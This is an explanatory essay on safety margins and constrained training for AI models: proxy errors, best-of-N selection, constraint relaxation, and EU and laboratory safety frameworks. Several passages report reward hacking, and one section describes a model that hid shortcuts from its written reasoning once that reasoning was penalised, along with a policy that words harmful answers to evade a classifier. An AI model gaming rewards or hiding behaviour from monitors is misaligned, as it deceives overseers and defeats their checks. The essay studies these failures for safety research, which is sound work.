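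To investigate whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of pieces of text with two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores and found nothing extreme enough to cause the failure they had proved possible. These results are mildly reassuring, but they measured the tails of the scores rather than the errors, and they tested reward models rather than cost models.

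Their favourable result also requires the errors to be independent of the true goal, which they think is not the case for real reward models. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the size of the error depends on the true goal and the candidates with the highest measured scores are the worst. Something similar could happen in a chatbot if the most harmful answers are also the hardest for a classifier to recognise.

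### When the policy can change what the proxy sees

Training can also find policies that keep the harm and remove only the signs the proxy detects. We can add an evasive policy to the two-policy example. It has the same reward (10) and true harm rate (0.30) as the free policy, but it words its answers so that the classifier flags only 5% of them.

With a limit of 0.10 and no margin, the best honest mixture earns 5.2, so switching to the evasive policy gains 4.8. With a margin of 0.05, only the cautious policy and the evasive one still meet the limit. The cautious policy earns 4, so the gain from switching rises to 6. Any larger margin excludes both, so no margin in this example removes the evasive policy while keeping a safe one.

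In October 2026, Google reported a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut here is a way of earning reward without doing the task as intended. During the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

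The 61% figure measures wording, not shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reporting that solutions with the characteristics of a shortcut became 26% more common. If that means 26% more shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A developer who used open discussion of shortcuts as the proxy cost would have seen a large improvement while the true cost was rising.

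The run was small and was not part of training any production model. In a comparable run where the training signal could not depend on the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A policy can also change what the proxy measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation system whose suggestions alter its user's preferences, and optimising its measure can then harm the user's interests. Tests on a fixed dataset miss this problem because the system's suggestions do not change the data.

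### Experiments with learned reward models

Researchers have studied this problem mostly with rewards, where the equivalent failure is a measured reward higher than the true one. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained proxy models on its preferences. As policies moved further from their starting point, their true reward rose roughly with the square root of the distance, then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that the same problem persists in newer methods, including ones that don't train a separate reward model.

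*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 while the true reward averaged 0.03. Training had pushed the surface features about as far as the length limit allowed. A stricter requirement on the proxy would have demanded more of the same features, and there was no reason to expect this to improve the legal reasoning.

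More training data can improve a learned proxy, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each proxy choose the best of up to 8,192 answers. They found that the highest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

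√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%.

The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M fitted the results almost equally well, and the true reward came from a model rather than from people. In practice, it makes sense to let K grow with log M, since a smaller K leaves some of what the proxy has learned unused and a larger one risks exploiting its errors.

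### Experiments with a learned safety limit

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, by Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), provides the most direct evidence about safety limits. Their system generates several answers, discards those that a safety filter scores below a threshold, and returns the remaining answer with the highest estimated reward. The policy's weights don't change, but the selection pressure resembles that of training.

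In a toy version, 39% of candidate answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The reward model's errors were five times as spread out on the unsafe answers that passed as on the safe ones. Going from one candidate to 8,192 raised the unsafe share of returned answers from about 2.3% to 99.96% and lowered the average true reward from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the answers that passed kept the unsafe share near its original level, so the search for high reward caused the increase.

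A margin would have solved this toy problem. The threshold was 0.80, and the filter scored safe answers at 0.95 and the unsafe answers that passed at 0.90. Raising the threshold to 0.92 would have removed every unsafe answer. But if the two scores had been swapped, the same change would have removed every safe answer and kept the unsafe ones. A stricter threshold helps only if the filter tends to rank unsafe answers below safe ones in the range where the threshold moves.

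Wachi and colleagues then tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. The filter's threshold was already strict, at 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, a separate classifier labeled 9.1% of the returned answers unsafe with one candidate per prompt and 13.4% with 256. In most of the unsafe cases with 256 candidates, a safe answer had also passed the filter, but the reward model scored the unsafe one higher.

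Replacing the reward model lowered the unsafe share at 256 candidates to 6.8%, with the same candidate answers, filter and threshold. A developer therefore could not have worked out the right safety margin from the filter's accuracy alone, because the margin also depends on which of the filter's mistakes the reward model scores highly.

Raising the filter's threshold can weaken a guarantee given in the same paper. For a given average squared error in the filter, the bound on the unsafe share of passing answers is inversely proportional to the product of the squared threshold and the share of answers that pass. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 increases its square by 41%, so the guarantee becomes weaker if the change also cuts the share of answers that pass by more than 29%. The actual unsafe share may still fall.

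### Learning the constraint from demonstrations

If no available proxy is good enough, a developer can try to infer the constraint from experts who already behave safely. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, do this for limits on average cost. In its theoretical form, their method repeats two steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest reward under the current guess at the cost function, and add it to a list.
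2. Change the cost function to make the policies on the list as costly as possible, while keeping the experts' average cost within the limit.

If the learner finds a way to get more reward than the experts, the method infers that something stopped the experts from doing the same, and raises the cost of that behaviour. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the policies converge to the experts' behaviour if only one policy achieves the experts' reward. Their practical version simplifies the second step and loses this guarantee, though it still converged in their experiments.

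The method assumes that the developer knows the experts' reward function. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether an expert avoided an action because it was forbidden or because it was unrewarding. For example, a driver who never takes a certain road may be obeying a sign or know a faster route.

Even with a known reward, many constraints fit the same behaviour. Doubling every cost and the limit changes nothing, which is why Gaurav and colleagues fix the limit in advance. Other ambiguities do matter. Suppose the experts are human agents who never discuss drug doses or poisons with customers. They might be following a rule against those two topics, or a broader rule against all medical questions. The two rules allow different answers about vaccines, and if no customer asked about vaccines, the demonstrations don't show which rule is right.

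The experts' margin is also hard to recover. If their harm rate is 0.08, they may be using all of a limit of 0.08, or they may be leaving a margin of 0.02 below a limit of 0.10. A method that assumes the experts earn as much reward as the limit allows will infer a limit of 0.08. A developer who then adds another margin of 0.02 will train to 0.06 and may give up reward for protection that the experts' margin already provides.

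*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) infers a penalty, rather than a limit, for each undesirable state, action or feature. In the paper's grid-world tests, reaching the goal earned 10 and each constraint violation had a penalty of 50. A penalty of 500 might lead to similar paths, because 50 is already enough to make most detours worthwhile. The paper notes that many reward functions can produce the same behaviour, and it chooses among them with a statistical rule that makes high-reward paths exponentially more likely. This gives a single answer, which depends partly on the rule.

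### Mixtures of policies known to be safe

A more cautious approach avoids choosing among the possible constraints. Suppose the developer has several policies and knows from long experience that each one's true cost is within the limit b, but has no formula for the cost. If the developer picks policy i with probability pᵢ at the start of each conversation, the true cost of the mixture is

p₁C(π₁) + p₂C(π₂) + … ≤ b

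An average of numbers that are at most b is also at most b. This holds for every average-cost constraint that the known policies satisfy, including constraints nobody has written down. The argument requires no extra margin for proxy errors because it doesn't use a proxy.

Without further information about the cost, the developer can guarantee safety only for behaviour that such mixtures can reproduce. For any other pattern of states and actions, some cost function would put all the known policies within the limit and the new pattern outside it. This follows from a standard result in geometry, that a plane can separate a point from a convex set that doesn't contain it.

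The mixture's choice of policy must not depend on the conversation. Suppose policy A has a harm rate of 0.02 on medicine and 0.18 on chemistry, while policy B has the reverse. If the topics are equally common, both policies average 0.10, and so does any random mixture of them. But a system that sends chemistry questions to A and medical questions to B has a harm rate of 0.18, so combining parts of safe policies can produce an unsafe one.

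When reward is a single measure, this caution rules out any improvement over the policies already available, because a mixture can't get more reward than the best policy in it. Mixtures are more useful when the task changes and a different known policy becomes the best one, or when another limit, such as one on refusals, makes a combination necessary. The guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different questions from those the policies' record is based on.

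### A larger margin or a better measure

The normal model lets us compare these remedies. With a mean of 5, a target of 2 and equal variances, the margin is 3. Halving the standard deviation of the proxy's error reduces the margin to 0.75. Each unit of tightening reduces reward by at least the multiplier λ, so the better proxy preserves at least 2.25λ of reward. If the resources needed to improve the proxy are worth less than that, improving it is better than using the larger margin.

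Averaging four equally accurate proxies has the same effect if their errors are independent. But classifiers trained on the same labelled answers often make the same mistakes. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, four proxies reduce the margin only to about 1.9, and adding more cannot bring it below 1.5. A developer gains more from combining measures that work in different ways, such as a classifier, a group of human experts and a record of real incidents, than from using several copies of one classifier.

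If errors are heavy-tailed, a plain average is a poor way to combine the measures, because one very low reading can pull it down. Requiring every measure to meet the limit is safer, since a harmful policy then passes only if all of them read too low. It also rejects more safe policies, so it too gives up some reward. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation, but the title of one says that it does not eliminate the problem.

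The developer can also optimise less. In the heavy-tailed table, the developer does best by stopping near a reading of 2. Developers often stop early by limiting how far the policy moves from the starting model. But Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying very close to the starting model and being no more useful than it. They don't claim that ordinary training would find those policies.

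Wachi and colleagues tested a method that spreads its choices over more of the answers that pass the filter, whereas the ordinary method always returns the one with the highest estimated reward. The new method greatly reduced the failure in the toy problem. But with the better of the two reward models, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the ordinary method. Weaker optimisation limits how far the system can exploit errors, but it also loses some of the benefit of a reward model that ranks safe answers higher.

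The case for a larger margin is therefore strongest when the proxy's errors are modest, roughly normal and unrelated to what the policy is doing. A developer can check for this by training policies at several limits and having experts grade them. In the normal model with equal variances, the true cost should fall by about 0.5 for each drop of 1 in the proxy reading. If the true cost stops falling while the reading keeps dropping, a larger margin won't help, and the developer should fix the measure or optimise less.

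If the policy has learned to do harm in ways the proxy doesn't detect, better measurement is the most promising remedy, but training on the new measure may teach the policy to evade that one too. It is safer to keep at least one measure out of training and use it only for checking. This protection weakens if the developer keeps retraining until the held-out measure looks good, as it does when test prompts are reused.

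## Changing the margin as evidence comes in

A margin chosen before training reflects what the developer knew at the time. The developer may later learn that it was larger than necessary, or that users and models have changed enough to require a larger one. A cautious developer can start with a baseline policy already known to meet the limit, then shift to a less familiar policy as its harm rate becomes clearer.

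### Mixing a new policy with a baseline

Suppose the baseline's harm rate is at most β, and the developer has a candidate policy that may be more useful. The data so far show only that the candidate's harm rate is at most w, an upper confidence bound. If w is within the limit b, the candidate can handle every conversation. Otherwise, the developer chooses at random before each conversation and uses the baseline with probability

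(w − b) / (w − β)

This is the smallest share that keeps the mixture's harm rate within b even if the candidate is as harmful as the data allow. With a limit of 0.10, the rule gives these shares:

| Upper bound on the candidate's harm rate (w) | Baseline's share if β = 0.05 | Baseline's share if β = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.30 | 80% | 95% |
| 0.15 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.12 | 29% | 67% |
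| 0.10 or lower | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, the developer knows nothing about the candidate and allows for every answer being harmful. The candidate still handles about 5% of conversations with the safer baseline and 1% with the other. Data from those conversations lower w, which lets the candidate handle more.

The rule has no explicit training margin, but w includes one. Suppose the candidate's true harm rate is 0.12 and β is 0.05. When w is 0.30, the mixture's true harm rate is 0.064, so the realised slack is 0.036. When w falls to 0.15, the true rate is 0.085 and the slack is 0.015. The slack shrinks as the evidence improves, so the developer doesn't have to decide when to reduce it.

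Zuo and Stradi analyse an algorithm called S-OPS that applies this rule in every training episode. It chooses candidates using the lowest costs consistent with the data, so it doesn't reject a good policy just because nobody has tried it. It then uses the highest plausible cost to set the baseline's share. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, whereas the strict guarantee described earlier covers only the finished policy.

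That expectation averages over the random choice between policies, so a user who gets the candidate faces its full harm rate. The guarantee also requires the environment and the cost distribution to stay the same during training, although the rewards may change between episodes.

### Finding a safer baseline first

The further the starting baseline is below the limit, the faster the developer can test candidates. Let d = b − β be the baseline's known margin, which may be much smaller than the Slater margin ζ.

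Zuo and Stradi measure performance by regret, the total reward lost over T episodes compared with the best single policy within the limit. For S-OPS, they prove a bound on regret of order √T/d. In October 2026 they introduced MA-OPS, which first looks for a policy with a larger margin and then uses it as the baseline for S-OPS. This changes the bound to

√T/ζ + 1/(dζ)

They write ρ for the Slater margin. Ignoring constants, logarithms and problem size, the bound falls from 100,000 to 22,000 when d = 0.01, ζ = 0.05 and there are a million episodes. The search contributes 2,000 of the 22,000.

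During the search, MA-OPS repeatedly selects the policy that could have the largest margin, given the data, and calculates the smallest margin that policy could have. Once the smallest margin is at least half the largest, the search stops and the policy becomes the new baseline, with a margin of at least ζ/2. Until then, MA-OPS mixes each policy it tries with the original baseline, using the rule above.

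Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays within the limit in every episode can improve on this dependence on T, d and ζ by more than logarithmic factors. Suppose one of two untested policies is the safest available and the other is well over the limit. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ζ² trials, or 400 in this example. But a baseline with a small margin can offset the harm from only a few trials, so the share of episodes that can be used for trials is on the order of d/ζ, or one in five. The search therefore takes about 2,000 episodes, which is the 1/(dζ) term.

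The √T/ζ term remains even with the best possible baseline. Over a million episodes, the developer can't reliably distinguish a useful policy that exactly meets the limit from one that exceeds it by 0.001. To be safe in both cases, the developer has to use a safer policy with a margin of 0.05 for about 2% of the episodes, or 20,000. If the useful policy was within the limit all along, the reward lost in those episodes was lost unnecessarily.

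Like the earlier sample bounds, these results are impractical for large problems. With 100 states, three actions, and margins of 1% and 5% of the highest possible cost, the full bound on the length of the search is 60 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The order of the search may still be useful to a developer whose only safe chatbot has a harm rate of 0.09, who could look for one at 0.05 before looking for a more useful one. Even if the safer chatbot is not very useful, it would allow a candidate whose harm rate has an upper bound of 0.30 to handle 20% of conversations instead of 5%.

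### Safe Bayesian optimisation

A related method adjusts a few numerical settings, such as a filter's threshold, and gradually widens the range of settings it treats as safe. Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause introduced a well-known version called SafeOpt in 2015. It starts from a setting already known to be safe and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to estimate the results of nearby settings and the uncertainty in each estimate. It tests only settings that it can show to be safe with high probability.

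Suppose a setting between 0 and 1 controls how readily a chatbot answers borderline requests, and the harm rate can rise by at most 0.02 for each increase of 0.1 in the setting. Tests at 0.30 give an upper bound of 0.07 on the harm rate. If the limit is 0.10, every setting up to 0.45 must be safe. If tests at 0.45 then give an upper bound of 0.08, the safe range extends to 0.55.

The guarantee assumes a limit on how fast harm can rise. If the chatbot suddenly starts answering a dangerous kind of request at 0.42, the first extension of the range already includes unsafe settings. The method can also miss a good setting that lies beyond an unsafe region, because it never crosses one. It works best for tuning a few parameters, so it suits a filter or a penalty weight better than the billions of parameters in a language model.

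### Loosening a limit at a chosen price

The developer may also find during training that the limit itself was unrealistic. They can then use resilient constrained learning, a method from Hounie and colleagues that loosens the limit until the extra reward from loosening it slightly more equals the extra penalty for doing so.

A common choice of penalty is ku²/2, where the developer picks k. The extra penalty per unit of loosening is then ku, and the extra reward is the multiplier λ, so the two are equal at

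u = λ / k

*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives the same formula for training the successive layers of a neural network under constraints. In the two-policy example, λ is 24. If k is 1,200, the relaxation is 0.02, so the limit rises from 0.10 to 0.12. This increases the reward by 0.48 and incurs a penalty of 0.24.

This formula uses the multiplier at the loosened limit, which may differ from the multiplier at the starting limit. In the three-policy example, loosening the limit gains 40 in reward per unit of harm up to 0.10, and 20 per unit after that. If the limit starts at 0.08, it has been relaxed by 0.02 when it reaches 0.10, and the penalty for going further is 24 per unit. That is less than 40 but more than 20, so the limit stops at 0.10.

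If the developer set an impossible limit of 0.02 in the two-policy example, the same penalty would move it to 0.05, the lowest achievable rate, and no further.

The developer doesn't need to know λ in advance. In each round, Hounie and colleagues' algorithm improves the model under the current multipliers, then increases each relaxation if its multiplier exceeds the extra penalty and decreases it if it doesn't. It also raises the multiplier of any limit that the model still exceeds after the relaxation. In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro extend the approach to policies and search for the policy and its limits at the same time.

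### Capping the multiplier

If the penalty is proportional to u, say γu, each unit of loosening adds the same penalty, γ. A limit then stays the same if its multiplier is below γ and loosens if its multiplier is above γ. *Everywhere Learning* (June 2026) proves that this is equivalent to capping the multiplier at γ during training, which takes very little extra code.

Such a cap can drastically loosen a single limit on an average. In the two-policy example, a cap of 30 changes nothing because λ is 24. A cap of 20 raises the limit from 0.10 to 0.30, because each unit of loosening gains 24 and incurs a penalty of only 20. A developer who caps the multiplier to keep training stable could therefore remove the safety limit unintentionally.

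*Everywhere Learning* applies the cap to a different problem, in which every possible input has its own limit and multiplier. An input's multiplier is large when its limit strongly affects the best achievable result but the input rarely appears in the data. A training sample may miss such inputs. The paper's bound on the resulting error includes a term proportional to the cap, so a lower cap makes results on the training sample more reliable but permits larger violations.

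An example in the paper shows how badly sampling can fail without a cap. The goal is to choose a number θ as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any value that a random quantity x can take. Since x can come arbitrarily close to 0, the correct answer is 0. A learner has only a sample of x and sets θ to the smallest value in it. If values near 0 are rare enough, the error shrinks only with the logarithm of the sample size, so halving the error requires squaring the number of samples.

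In the main experiment, a model predicted whether a team of AI agents would solve each coding problem in two collections, one much smaller than the other. Compared with ordinary training, training with limits on every example and capped multipliers improved accuracy by 10.0% on the smaller collection and reduced it by 0.7% on the larger one. Both versions with limits also produced fewer very large errors than ordinary training, though the capped version produced more than the uncapped one.

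### Whether limits should loosen where safety is expensive

These methods loosen a limit more when meeting it reduces reward more, so they may loosen the most important limits the most. If dangerous chemistry questions are hard to refuse without also refusing useful ones, the chemistry limit has a large multiplier and loosens more than the others. Capping the multipliers of individual inputs has a similar problem, because the largest multipliers can belong to rare inputs with serious consequences.

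Relaxing a constraint can hurt those it was meant to protect, as an experiment by Hounie and colleagues shows. They trained one image classifier for many clients with different data and required that no client do much worse than average. They then ranked the clients by accuracy, once under strict limits and once under relaxed ones, and compared clients of equal rank. In one test on pictures of clothing, accuracy was higher with relaxed limits at 92% of the ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points, but the largest drop at any rank was 23.3 points. The limits loosened most for the clients the requirement was meant to protect, those with more of the less common images.

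The main reply is that a strict limit can be wrong too. In another experiment, Hounie and colleagues required a handwritten-digit classifier to handle rotated, shifted and resized images, whether or not the test images varied in those ways. On shifted images, accuracy was 94.64% with no limits, 93.74% with strict limits and 95.21% with relaxed ones. Strict limits did worse than no limits because some of the requirements didn't fit the data. In the experiment with clients, some clients also had larger violations on new data under strict limits than under relaxed ones.

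But loosening a limit also weakens what it enforces. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes this trade-off in forecasting, where looser limits improve average accuracy but do less to control errors at particular future times. A developer can at least see the relaxation and decide whether to accept it, and can set a much larger k for severe harms.

The reply is convincing when a limit is a guess about what is achievable, as with a target for refusals or equal accuracy. It is much weaker when the limit is the most harm the developer can justify, because a higher λ doesn't make the harm more acceptable. Choosing a margin by expected loss also gives a smaller margin when λ is higher, but the effect is mild. With an error of 0.01 and a harm of 5, doubling λ from 24 to 48 reduces the best margin from 0.021 to 0.017. The formula u = λ/k would double the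 relaxation, from 0.02 to 0.04.

A possible compromise is to train to a harm-rate limit of 0.08 and allow a relaxation of at most 0.02. Training can then use up the margin where safety would greatly reduce performance, but the relaxed limit can't exceed the true limit of 0.10. If training uses the whole margin, though, none is left to absorb errors in the measured harm rate.

### The safety margin in the EU's code

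The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 10 July 2025, also asks for a margin in its rules for the most advanced AI models. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories.

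That chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. Under Measure 4.1, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as tiers of model capability, and must justify them. They must then include a safety margin when they decide whether a model meets the criteria. The margin has to take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in

- the sources of risk, such as abilities that improve after the assessment
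- the assessment itself, for example because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards, which people may get around or switch off

The measure requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and gives no number. A number would be hard to apply, since the code also lets developers estimate risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Developers who use capability tiers could leave a margin by applying one tier's safeguards to any model that tests near the top of the tier below.

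The code uses the same margin to cover errors in the assessment, failures of safeguards and growth in the risk. As with the aircraft safety factor, a developer that sets one margin without explaining what each part is for could therefore count the same part twice, once for weak tests and again for a filter that might fail.

The code makes the margin easier to examine. Before releasing a model, the developer must give the EU's AI Office details of the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. Developers must also reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner after a serious incident or a significant weakening of the safeguards. They may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, and must act in advance if those risks are likely to become unacceptable soon.

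### Buffers in laboratories' own frameworks

AI laboratories need a buffer partly because a model can gain abilities between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, stated its buffer as a multiple of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Anthropic was to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold since the last tests, and to set the warning level low enough that a model that passed would stay below the dangerous level until its effective compute had grown sixfold from the level at which it passed.

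Other laboratories used multiples of effective compute to schedule tests. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Such an interval isn't itself a buffer, because it doesn't set how far below the dangerous level a model must be to pass.

Later versions relied less on these numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares frameworks from that year, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's version kept a fourfold increase as one trigger for a new assessment, but replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much test results might improve before the next round. OpenAI dropped its doubling rule, and Google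 DeepMind used alert thresholds meant to warn before a model reaches a critical level of ability.

METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published a template for frameworks under the EU's code. The template also calls for "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number.

A margin set as a multiple of compute is easy to check, but it misses improvements from fine-tuning, better tools or more time to reason about each answer. A margin based on a forecast can include all of these. But outsiders can see when a factor of six is cut to three, while a slightly more optimistic forecast could shrink the margin just as much without anyone noticing. Laboratories could reduce this problem by publishing each forecast and later comparing it with the results.

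### When a good record justifies a smaller margin

A developer can safely reduce the part of a margin that covers sampling error from limited testing as it runs more tests, but not the part that covers errors in the cost measure or changes in what users ask. Suppose sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.01, the other errors combined have the same standard deviation, and the two are independent. A 95% margin for both is about 0.023, and removing the sampling error lowers it only to about 0.016.

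The code's reference to the accuracy of similar assessments suggests a more complete method. Before each release, the developer predicts the harm rate. After the release, experts grade a large random sample of real conversations, and the developer records how far the true rate was above or below the prediction. These differences include every kind of error that the experts can detect. If they are roughly normal and the next model resembles the previous ones, a 95% margin is

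average error + t × SD × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of past predictions and t comes from Student's t distribution. The table assumes that true rates have been 0.005 higher than predicted on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Past predictions | Margin |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.024 |
| 30 | 0.022 |
| Unlimited | 0.021 |

A longer record justifies a smaller margin here, but most of the reduction comes early. After ten releases, the developer would gain more by making the predictions more accurate than by waiting for a longer record.

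The size of past errors is more informative than the absence of violations. If ten releases with a margin of 0.05 produced no violation, the developer knows only that the error never exceeded 0.05. A smaller margin may be reasonable if the largest error was 0.012, but the developer shouldn't reduce it if the largest was 0.048, because that release nearly broke the limit. Bridge designers who removed protection after decades of success knew that earlier bridges had stood, but often didn't know how close those bridges had come to failing.

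A clean record is also evidence only about the conditions that produced it. If a filter blocked harmful answers throughout, the record doesn't show that the model would be safe without the filter. A record from before someone published a way around the safeguards is weak evidence of the harm rate afterwards.

### Rare harms and new models

For rare harms, a long clean record may be only weak evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a chatbot never causes a certain catastrophe and that it does so once in a million conversations. After 100,000 conversations without one, the probability that the chatbot is safe has risen only from 50% to about 52%. It takes about three million such conversations to reach 95%. A developer who reduced the margin after the first 100,000 would be relying almost entirely on the original guess.

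Safety records also carry over poorly from one model to the next. Ten safe models in a row provide only ten observations about the next model, however many millions of conversations each one handled. Even if every model had the same independent chance of being dangerous, ten safe ones would only rule out a chance above 26%, at 95% confidence. In practice, new models are usually more capable than earlier ones, so the true chance may be rising.

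The developer could release a new model gradually, using the mixing rule with the previous model as the baseline. Suppose the previous model's harm rate is at most 0.07 and tests show the new model's is at most 0.16. With a limit of 0.10, the new model can handle a third of conversations at first, and more as the evidence improves.

Severe harms make this much slower. If one conversation could do a thousand times as much damage as an ordinary harmful one, the upper bound on an untested model's average harm is 1,000. The rule would let it handle only about 3 conversations in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that such catastrophes add no more than 0.03 to the average harm, the developer would need about 100,000 trial conversations without a catastrophe. It would be better to run those trials in a test environment, where a catastrophic answer can't harm anyone.
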